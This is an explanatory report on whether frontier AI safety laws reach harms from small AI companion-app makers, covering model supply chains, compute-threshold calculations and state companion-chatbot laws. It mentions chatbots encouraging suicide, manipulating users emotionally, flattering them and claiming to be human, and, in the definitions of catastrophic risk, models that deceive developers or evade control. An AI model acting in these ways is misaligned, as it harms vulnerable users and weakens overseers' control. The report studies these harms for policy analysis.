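# Do safety rules for frontier AI developers miss the harms done by small app makers?

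## Who makes an AI companion app, and what the dispute is about

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company sells as an ongoing friend, confidant, girlfriend or boyfriend. Often, a small firm rents or downloads the language model that writes the replies from the company that trained it, then builds an app around it. Several AI safety laws apply only to companies that train very large models, so they don't cover such a firm even if its app harms users. Legislators, regulators and researchers disagree about who should be held responsible when an app does harm, and whether doing so requires new laws.

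Some companion services report tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the data firm Appfigures of 337 companion apps that earned revenue in mid-2025. Of these, 128 had appeared that year, and the top tenth took 89% of the revenue. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) includes interviews with four small developers. Noé Campo built Seewa AI by himself in three weeks, and had nearly 400 users and roughly $100 a month in recurring revenue at the time of his interview. Rudolf Fancsiki runs a role-play app from Romania with his wife. An app with a tiny staff can still reach many users. Minh Luong ran OpenCharacter alone until he sold it, and he says it now has 100,000 users.

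### From the model to the user

The chain starts with the model supplier, which trains a general-purpose model and offers it to others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are examples, and policy papers also call them upstream developers. The app maker offers a product to the public. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also includes the businesses around these two: cloud companies that rent out computing power, data sellers, sites such as Hugging Face that host models for download, and app stores. One company can have several of these roles. For example, OpenAI supplies models and also runs a store for products that other people make with them.

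An app maker can get its model in three ways. The quickest is to pay a supplier, based on usage, for access to a model that stays on the supplier's servers. The app sends each message there and receives a reply. The supplier sets terms of use and can close the account. Triple Minds, which builds companion apps for clients, warns them that commercial services such as Claude restrict explicit content.

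The alternative is to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) the supplier has released. The app maker runs it on its own or rented machines, and the supplier need not be involved any further. The app maker can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of data, such as romantic dialogue, to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited by Williams and colleagues. Some suppliers also allow fine-tuning through paid access, so the two routes overlap.

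The remaining possibility is to train a model from scratch, which even large companion companies have backed away from. Character.AI, a platform with millions of users, began by training its own. In August 2024 it announced that it would make more use of other companies' models now that many more existed, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced on his software blog. Its chief executive later told Wired that it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, Futurism reported. A firm of ten people is very unlikely to start training its own models when a company with a billion-dollar valuation has moved away from doing so. Luong avoided the choice by letting OpenCharacter users plug in any model they liked, including open models stripped of their safety guardrails.

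The app maker adds a wrapper, a slightly dismissive term for an interface, instructions and perhaps some light further training around another company's model. In rough outline, when the user sends a message, the app's software assembles a longer text. This text begins with persona instructions, which give the character a name, an age, a history and a manner of speaking, and perhaps list subjects to avoid. Notes saved from past chats come next, followed by the recent conversation and the new message. The model generates a continuation, and the app displays it as the companion's reply. The app maker also adds an age gate, which may be a single tickbox, and a billing system that keeps some features for subscribers.

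Much of what feels like the companion's own initiative comes from the wrapper. Campo built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days, with a message based on their last conversation (for example, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"). Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code of twelve open-source projects, four of them full companion systems. They found timers that wake the model while the user is away. The model may then add to its notes about the user, write a diary entry about its own day or send a message. They also found that whether a limit on such contact works depends on where the developer put it. Program code can block a message outright, whereas an instruction in the prompt relies on the model to comply.

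It is hard to tell from outside whether a companion app's behavior comes from the app itself or the underlying model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited five of the most popular companion apps and recorded 171 instances of design that presents the character as human. It traced 67 to the apps' interfaces and 84 to material the model generated, but could not determine the source of the other 20. Even the 84 cannot be attributed to the model supplier alone, because the app maker's persona instructions shape what the model generates. Ordinary users have less information than the auditors did. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* argues that companies should disclose which model a branded chatbot uses, much as food labels list ingredients.

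### Intimate uses and the harms at stake

Romantic companions are the clearest example of an intimate use. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) sorts 110 companion platforms by purpose, and its "mating" class covers those that offer flirting and sexual role-play. Informal therapy is another intimate use, in which people talk about their depression or their marriage with a chatbot that isn't licensed to treat them. In Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a survey of people aged 18 to 24 in the UK, two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, and one in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions. Older people do it too. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that more people are turning to AI tools for personal support. Sexual image tools, which generate nudes or explicit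 scenes on request, belong in the same group. So do talking toys, such as a stuffed bear that uses a language model to answer a child.

None of these uses is unique to small firms. Feng and colleagues point out that people also make their own companions from ChatGPT or Claude by giving the model a persona and a memory.

Complaints about such products fall into five kinds, and the first is that they expose minors to sexual content. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion platforms and found that many did not ask for verifiable proof of age. App-store ratings are also a weak filter. Rijo reports that the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io found that 2,589 of 4,346 companion apps, or 60%, had a rating that opens them to minors. That figure covers all kinds of companion apps and does not show how many contain sexual content.

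The most serious complaint is that companion apps encourage self-harm. The Bureau found a popular character that was looking for a "perfect suicide partner", and Rauh and colleagues cite a press report that a chatbot from the company Chai encouraged a man to end his life. Dependence is more common and harder to identify. Luong said that his average user spent about half an hour a day on OpenCharacter and that the top 1% spent three to four hours. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) draws on earlier studies to list recurring failures of these products, including dependence, emotional manipulation and the replacement of professional care.

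Companion apps can also expose private conversations. Seewa AI promised users that their chats were encrypted and stayed between them and the companion, but Campo could read every chat and see the photos users had uploaded, about a third of which were tagged "intimate". A leak would expose all of this to strangers. The apps can harm people who have never opened one, too, through sexual images made without their consent. Indicator reported on a close review of 30 companion apps. Fourteen let users upload a picture of a real person as the model for their companion, 19 could generate images, and nine could generate explicit ones.

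### What brings a company under a law

Laws that might reach these harms differ in their trigger, meaning the fact that brings a company within their scope.

One trigger is the size of the model or of the company that develops it. For models, the usual test is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to European Commission guidance, EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and puts extra safety duties on its supplier. A frontier rule is a law or commitment that covers only the developers of the largest or most capable models. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) criticizes compute thresholds but grants that they are practical, because outsiders can check the number and developers can assess it early.

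A deployment-based rule covers a product because of what it does or whom it serves, even if it runs on a small model. California's companion-chatbot law, for instance, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations.

The oldest kind of rule applies because of what a company does, whether or not it uses AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that process personal data. Consumer-protection law applies to companies of any size that deceive their customers, for example by falsely promising encryption.

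A single app can trigger all three kinds of duty at once. The model's size creates duties for its supplier, while the app's function and the way the firm treats its customers create duties for the app maker.

### Provider, deployer, developer

The vocabulary causes much avoidable confusion. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions reprinted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. A model becomes a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. A firm that sells a companion app under its own brand is therefore the provider of a system, even if it never trained a model. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes, such as a counselling charity that offers the app to its clients.

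In American debate, "deployer" usually means the firm that deals directly with the consumer. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), divides duties between developers and deployers. The deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain to the consumer what part the system played (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). An American who says "deployer" may well mean the app maker, while a European lawyer would mean the app maker's business customer.

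"Developer" is also ambiguous. In frontier rules it means the model supplier, but in the app trade it means anyone who writes the software, including Campo. Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model, which excludes firms that use a model unmodified. But they count prompting as a modification, so a wrapper with elaborate persona instructions is a borderline case.

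Fine-tuning could in principle make an app maker the provider of a new model under EU law, with the duties that brings. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If fine-tuning typically costs under 1% of the original training, and cost roughly tracks computation, an app maker would have to use more than thirty times the typical amount of computation to pass that threshold. The Commission intended something like this result. Its spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes should not carry an undue burden.

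### A firm of ten people, and four views

A hypothetical firm of ten people sells a romantic companion app for about $12 a month. Users choose the character's looks and temperament, tick a box to confirm their age, and chat. The app stores notes on what they say.

In version A, the firm buys access to a large model. Every message passes through the supplier's servers, the supplier's terms of use apply, and the supplier can cut the firm off. In version B, the firm has downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on romantic dialogue and put it on rented machines, so no model supplier handles the messages or can switch the model off. The user may notice no difference. The firm's basic position in EU law is also the same in both versions. It is the provider of an AI system, and ordinary amounts of fine-tuning do not make it the provider of a general-purpose model. Triple Minds describes a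 common pattern in which firms launch on paid access and later move to a fine-tuned open model.

Dividing responsibility is awkward because knowledge and control do not sit in the same place. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) puts the problem, suppliers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them, while the firms that adapt the models to the setting where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Four views compete over what should follow:

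- Frontier rules should stay narrow, covering only the developers of the largest or most capable models, and other law should deal with companion apps.
- Rules should follow the product and its use, so that whoever sells a romantic companion owes the same duties whatever the size of the firm or the model.
- Model suppliers should answer for what others build on their models.
- Authorities should enforce the data-protection, consumer-protection and liability law that already exists, and legislators should spare small firms new duties.

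## The case for keeping frontier rules narrow

Writers who want frontier rules to stay narrow think that a few rich companies may soon build models that could help someone kill a great many people, and that this danger needs its own law. They don't generally think companion apps are harmless, but they think such a law would work poorly for anything else.

### Few developers, extreme risks

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They are concerned that such systems could commit crimes on their own, deceive their developers, or help people make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. They admit that experts disagree about how to measure these risks and when they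 will arise. Partly because of this uncertainty, they think the chief task of a frontier law for now is to let the government and the public learn what the largest developers are dealing with.

A frontier safety law has to work before anyone is hurt. A court can order a company to pay damages after a single death, but no company could pay for the harm from an engineered pandemic.

A law meant to prevent harm needs a trigger that applies before the harm occurs, and computation has advantages as that trigger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that training a cutting-edge model takes a great deal of computation, and that developers can estimate the amount before they start. A model's abilities also tend to rise with the computation used to train it, though not smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply,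 and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way people score the tests. But if dangerous abilities can arrive this suddenly, a regulator who waits for proof of danger may act too late.

Computation on this scale is also expensive, so a threshold can pick out potentially dangerous systems "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers". California's legislators had the same aim when they passed SB 53, the state's frontier law. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they called for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

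The law's narrow scope was a political compromise as well as a matter of principle. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators cut the bill back to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030.

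The remaining part of the case is that different laws should handle different harms. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado writes, "Frontier AI laws are not specifically designed to protect privacy or civil rights." She puts discrimination, surveillance and data misuse in a separate layer of law, whose rules "attach to how people use a system, rather than how they build it". Statutes on companion chatbots would fit in that layer too. Maldonado wants the layers to refer to each other where useful, without making the frontier category a catch-all.

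SB 53 and its New York counterpart both provide that their duties are in addition to those in other laws and relieve nobody of them. These narrow frontier laws therefore don't give app makers or model suppliers a defense against consumer-protection cases.

### Whom the rules reach and what they require

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

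When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it protects its model weights from theft. Only large developers face the law's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or under 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

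New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, but the duties are somewhat stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for the office's work. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

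The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", although, as Maldonado notes, the supplier can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Article 55 adds extra duties for suppliers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Unlike California, the EU has no revenue test.

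The fourth set of rules, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signers promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and "morally binding" was Trump's description.

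The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials have since met the signers to set dates. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) writes that the companies are to hire auditors by December 31, and that control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. The accord needs no compute threshold because it covers only the companies that signed it.

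### One suicide, one leaked chat log

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
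- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act has the same definition.

If a man kills himself after his AI companion encourages him to, that one death is far short of the required number. If the same app contributed to 60 suicides over three years, that would still not be enough, because they would be 60 separate incidents. Encouragement is also not on the list of conduct, since criminal law ordinarily treats encouraging a suicide as a different offense from murder.

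A leaked chat log is even further from the definition. It kills nobody and is very unlikely to cause a billion dollars in property damage. The cause is probably a badly secured database at the app maker rather than anything the model did, and the definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

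A single death can count under another part of SB 53, which defines a "critical safety incident" to include any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing its weights or modifying them without authorization. The law does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot which urged suicide against its developer's instructions was out of control. That argument would be weak, and even if it worked, the result would be a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services, with no compensation for the family.

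The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health and fundamental rights, provided they can spread at scale along the supply chain. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes the death of one person. If a companion app runs on a model that poses systemic risk and a user dies, the model supplier may well have to report the death, but these duties would not require the app maker to do so. But the EU's code of practice for such suppliers concentrates on four dangers, which Maldonado lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation is much like the complaints about companion apps.

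If the man had been talking to ChatGPT, his death would still not be a catastrophe under California's definition, even though SB 53 would cover OpenAI as a company. Frontier rules therefore miss such harms whether small app makers or large companies cause them.

### How far a small firm is from the line

A rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate how much computation a small firm uses. Training a language model takes about

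C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. The model needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

Suppose the hypothetical ten-person firm that sells a romantic companion downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens of romantic dialogue. The fine-tuning compute is then C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Suppose also that the supplier originally trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, which is realistic for a recent model of this size.

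| Computation | FLOP | Multiple of the firm's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10^19 | 1 |
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5,000 |
| The original training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 15,000 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | about 208,000 |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | about 2.1 million |

Under the European Commission's test, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters doesn't change how many there are, so the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. The firm would need 5 trillion tokens of romantic dialogue to reach the threshold, and it has 1 billion.

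Even a firm that passed this test would not face the systemic-risk duties. The original training and the modification together would total 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

### When a small firm modifies a giant open model

The firm could cross the threshold, however, if it starts from a much larger model. Suppose a supplier trains a trillion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases the weights, and the firm fine-tunes it on the same billion tokens. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold. But SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total, which would make the firm's romantic version a frontier model.

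The text does not quite settle the separate question of whether the firm is then a frontier *developer*. A frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, only the firm's own computation counts, so the firm is clearly outside the law. On a less favorable reading, the statute's method of counting includes the original training run, so whoever trains the latest version inherits the whole total. The natural reading better fits both the wording and the legislators' stated wish to spare smaller companies.

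*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that under SB 1047, California's earlier bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a distinct covered model, while using less would have created only a "derivative" of the original. The governor vetoed that bill, and SB 53 has no equivalent threshold for fine-tuning.

Little would change for users if the law were read to cover the firm, because the resulting duties don't concern age checks, self-harm or the storage of intimate chats. The firm would have to publish a report with its model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. It would not need a frontier AI framework or face the civil penalty, because its revenue is far below $500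 million. It could also argue that a model retrained to play a girlfriend is no longer "designed for generality of output", as the definition requires.

### Is training compute a good proxy for danger?

The most damaging criticism of compute thresholds comes from people who want frontier regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, the month the governor vetoed SB 1047. The model used reinforcement learning to "think" before answering, and OpenAI released it with a much smaller version, o1-mini, when many people had expected the company's next frontier model to be a giant. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also improve when given more computing power while answering, which a count of training computation leaves out.

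The computation used to train a model is getting harder to count. The stages after initial training used to take about 1% of the total, and by 2025 industry observers put them at 10 to 20%. There are also questions about whether a developer should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or used in a run that failed and had to start again. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but they worry that different states will answer them differently and that companies will arrange their counting to stay under the threshold.

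Small models are also catching up. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training computation about every nine months. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table was trained with about 139 times less computation than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a gap of roughly seven doublings. A crude extrapolation of that trend suggests that, in a little over five years, a training run of the smaller size would match what 10^26 FLOP produces now. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs and picks up much of its behavior cheaply. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the 2026 amendments removed them.

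Meanwhile, the threshold will cover more models. According to Maldonado, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26 FLOP. She cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models may be ordinary by then.

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. The Institute for Law & AI article calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", to be updated as technology changes. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the legislature decides. The European Commission can itself amend the EU threshold.

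These criticisms are right that the threshold is a poor measure of danger. The o1-mini case is better evidence than any forecast, because it had already happened when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote. But it concerns coding and mathematics, which bear much more directly on the risk of cyberattacks than on the risk of biological weapons. The threshold may also still be the best measure available before training starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has yet found a better property of models to use as a trigger.

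### A better threshold would still leave companion apps out

Even if the threshold is a poor measure of danger, it doesn't follow that it should cover companion apps. A perfect threshold, one that caught every model able to help cause mass deaths and no others, would still exclude the ten-person firm, because a model can convincingly play a girlfriend without being any use to someone building a weapon.

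The changes critics propose would not cover the firm either. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier statutes "should cover large AI developers, not particular AI models or their uses". Under their approach, coverage might depend on a company's total annual spending on computation or AI research and development. A firm that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would be even more clearly exempt than it is now.

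Legislators could instead lower the compute threshold to cover the firm's model. They would have to set it below 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, even if the original training counted toward the total, and this would also cover a great many models that threaten nobody. The duties would also be the wrong ones. If only the compute threshold changed, the firm would have basic duties, such as publishing a short report on its model. If legislators lowered the revenue threshold as well, the firm would have to explain how it assesses the risk of biological weapons and how it guards weights that anyone can already download. Neither change would require the firm to do anything new for a user who turned out to be 13 or mentioned suicide.

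The criticism that legislators have dealt with one danger and left another alone still stands. Supporters of narrow rules can answer it only if other laws cover intimate harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, are already illegal, and they allow that others may need new laws. Maldonado's examples of the separate layer are rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California and amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, none of which is aimed at a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot.

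The White House also offered little on this point when it announced its accord. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would catch bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies that deceive their customers.

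## The case for rules that follow the product and its use

State legislatures have moved faster than the White House on companion apps. In 2026, Connecticut became the seventh state with a companion-chatbot law, after New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026). Supporters of deployment-based rules like these think that whoever designs and sells a companion app should be responsible for it, even if both the firm and its model are tiny.

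### The harm comes from how firms design the product

Suppose two firms download the same small open-weight model. One uses it to write catalogue descriptions for a furniture shop. The other uses it to run a chatbot called Mia that acts like an adoring 19-year-old and allows sexual conversation. Mia remembers what users confide, messages them when they stay away, and is open to anyone who ticks a box to confirm their age. If a 13-year-old boy ends up in a sexual relationship with Mia, the model's parameters explain little of it, because the furniture shop's tool uses the same parameters. The second firm chose the persona, the memory, the messages, the sexual content and the tickbox, and it could have changed any of them.

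The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, identifies a similar problem. It cites research finding that custom personas, avatars, voices and unprompted notifications strengthen the impression of a partner who is really there. It also cites a letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI companies that human-like design and manipulation to keep users are "dark patterns", design tricks that undermine people's ability to choose.

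Other trades already have rules based on what a business sells and to whom. A bar that serves alcohol to a 14-year-old breaks the law whether or not it brews its own beer, and small bars are not exempt. The bartender sees the customer. Similarly, an app maker runs the sign-up page and the billing, so it can check ages in a way that a distant model supplier can't. Unlike a compute threshold, a rule based on the product and its use also doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper.

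The argument works less well for flattery. According to the committee's analysis, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, arises when developers use human feedback to make a model more helpful. The analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior by users 49% more often than people's answers did. The model supplier usually does the training with human feedback, so an app maker that rents the model gets any sycophancy along with it. The app maker can test several models and choose the least sycophantic, but this doesn't help much if all of them flatter users.

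### California

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, applies to human-like chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. An "operator" is anyone, of any size, who makes a platform for such chatbots available to a user in the state. The ten-person firm is therefore an operator whether it rents a large model (version A) or runs its own fine-tuned copy of an open one (version B). A supplier that only sells the firm access to a model probably isn't an operator, because it doesn't make anything available to users directly.

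The core duties began on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis line, and the operator must publish its details. The operator must also warn that companions may be unsuitable for some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

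SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they *know* are minors to take a break every three hours, and to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. A firm that checks age only with a tickbox can claim it didn't know a user was a minor.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family can therefore sue the maker of a small app without waiting for an official to act.

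California has since replaced the weak part, the duties toward users known to be minors. Under SB 1119, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), an operator must either determine users' ages, relying first on age signals from the operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children.

Operators that admit children will have to assess the risks to those children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Unless a parent changes the settings, memory and push notifications must be off, and a child may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. An operator that keeps children out has far fewer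 duties, but it must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

The timing looks like a mistake. The new protections start on July 1, 2027, but the repeal of the old ones isn't delayed, and California laws ordinarily take effect on January 1. So for six months, operators will apparently not have to give known minors either SB 243's break reminders and limits on sexual content or the protections that replace them.

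### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", even if the system doesn't meet social needs or sustain a relationship (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the general business law*). The operator is whoever provides the system to a user.

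The act lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. A chatbot has one if, at any point in an interaction, it does any of the following:

- suggests that it is human or alive, or that it has human emotions;
- implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals;
- flatters the user or is sycophantic;
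- brings up the user's emotions without being asked;
- uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceives minors about its mechanical nature;
- simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified by regulation;
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
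- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
- puts user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
- produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

An operator may offer these features only if it doesn't actually know that the user is under 18 and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't. An operator that never checked therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the user's age. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the operator may accept a user's own word about their age only if the user says they are a minor. It must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

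A chatbot is exempt if the firm offers it solely for a business's internal use. It is also exempt if the firm offers it solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency, research or technical help, provided it cannot respond on other topics.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Each violation can cost the ten-person firm up to $25,000, about what 174 subscribers would pay it in a year at $12 a month. A court can also order the firm to give up its profits, pay damages, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. An earlier version let users sue, and The Business Council (2026), a New York business lobby, objected that private suits with punitive damages would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The signed text has no provision for such suits, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes.

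New York also has an older law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, which protects adults too. It defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a conversation about personal matters, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead*. Operators must refer users at risk to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are talking to an AI, at the start of a session and at least every three hours. Morrison Foerster puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 per day.

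### Connecticut's companions and Illinois's therapists

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or SB 5, contains both a frontier rule and a rule based on deployment. The frontier section protects whistleblowers at companies that train models above the same compute threshold California uses. The sections on AI companions take effect in January 2027 and apply to anyone who provides or operates a companion for a user, with no size threshold.

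An operator must have a protocol that detects clear signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and refers the user to help. If the signs continue after the first referral, the next referral must follow clinical best practice. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human. If a reasonable user could mistake the companion for a human, the operator must either keep a notice on screen or show one at the start of the day's first conversation and again every three hours, or every hour for minors.

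Further restrictions apply if the operator knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is under 18. This test is stricter than one that requires actual knowledge. A user who complains about his ninth-grade homework gives the operator reason to believe he is under 18, even if he ticked a box saying he was an adult. Only the attorney general enforces these sections.

SB 5 is unusually explicit about the supply chain. It excludes anyone who provides a model or system to "another individual or entity", to the extent that they do not "solely determine" its specific use, interface or setting. That clearly protects a model supplier whose customer builds a girlfriend app. The wording also lets a platform like OpenCharacter, whose users choose the model, argue that it provides a system to other individuals and doesn't solely determine its use. That argument is doubtful, because such a platform designs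 the interface.

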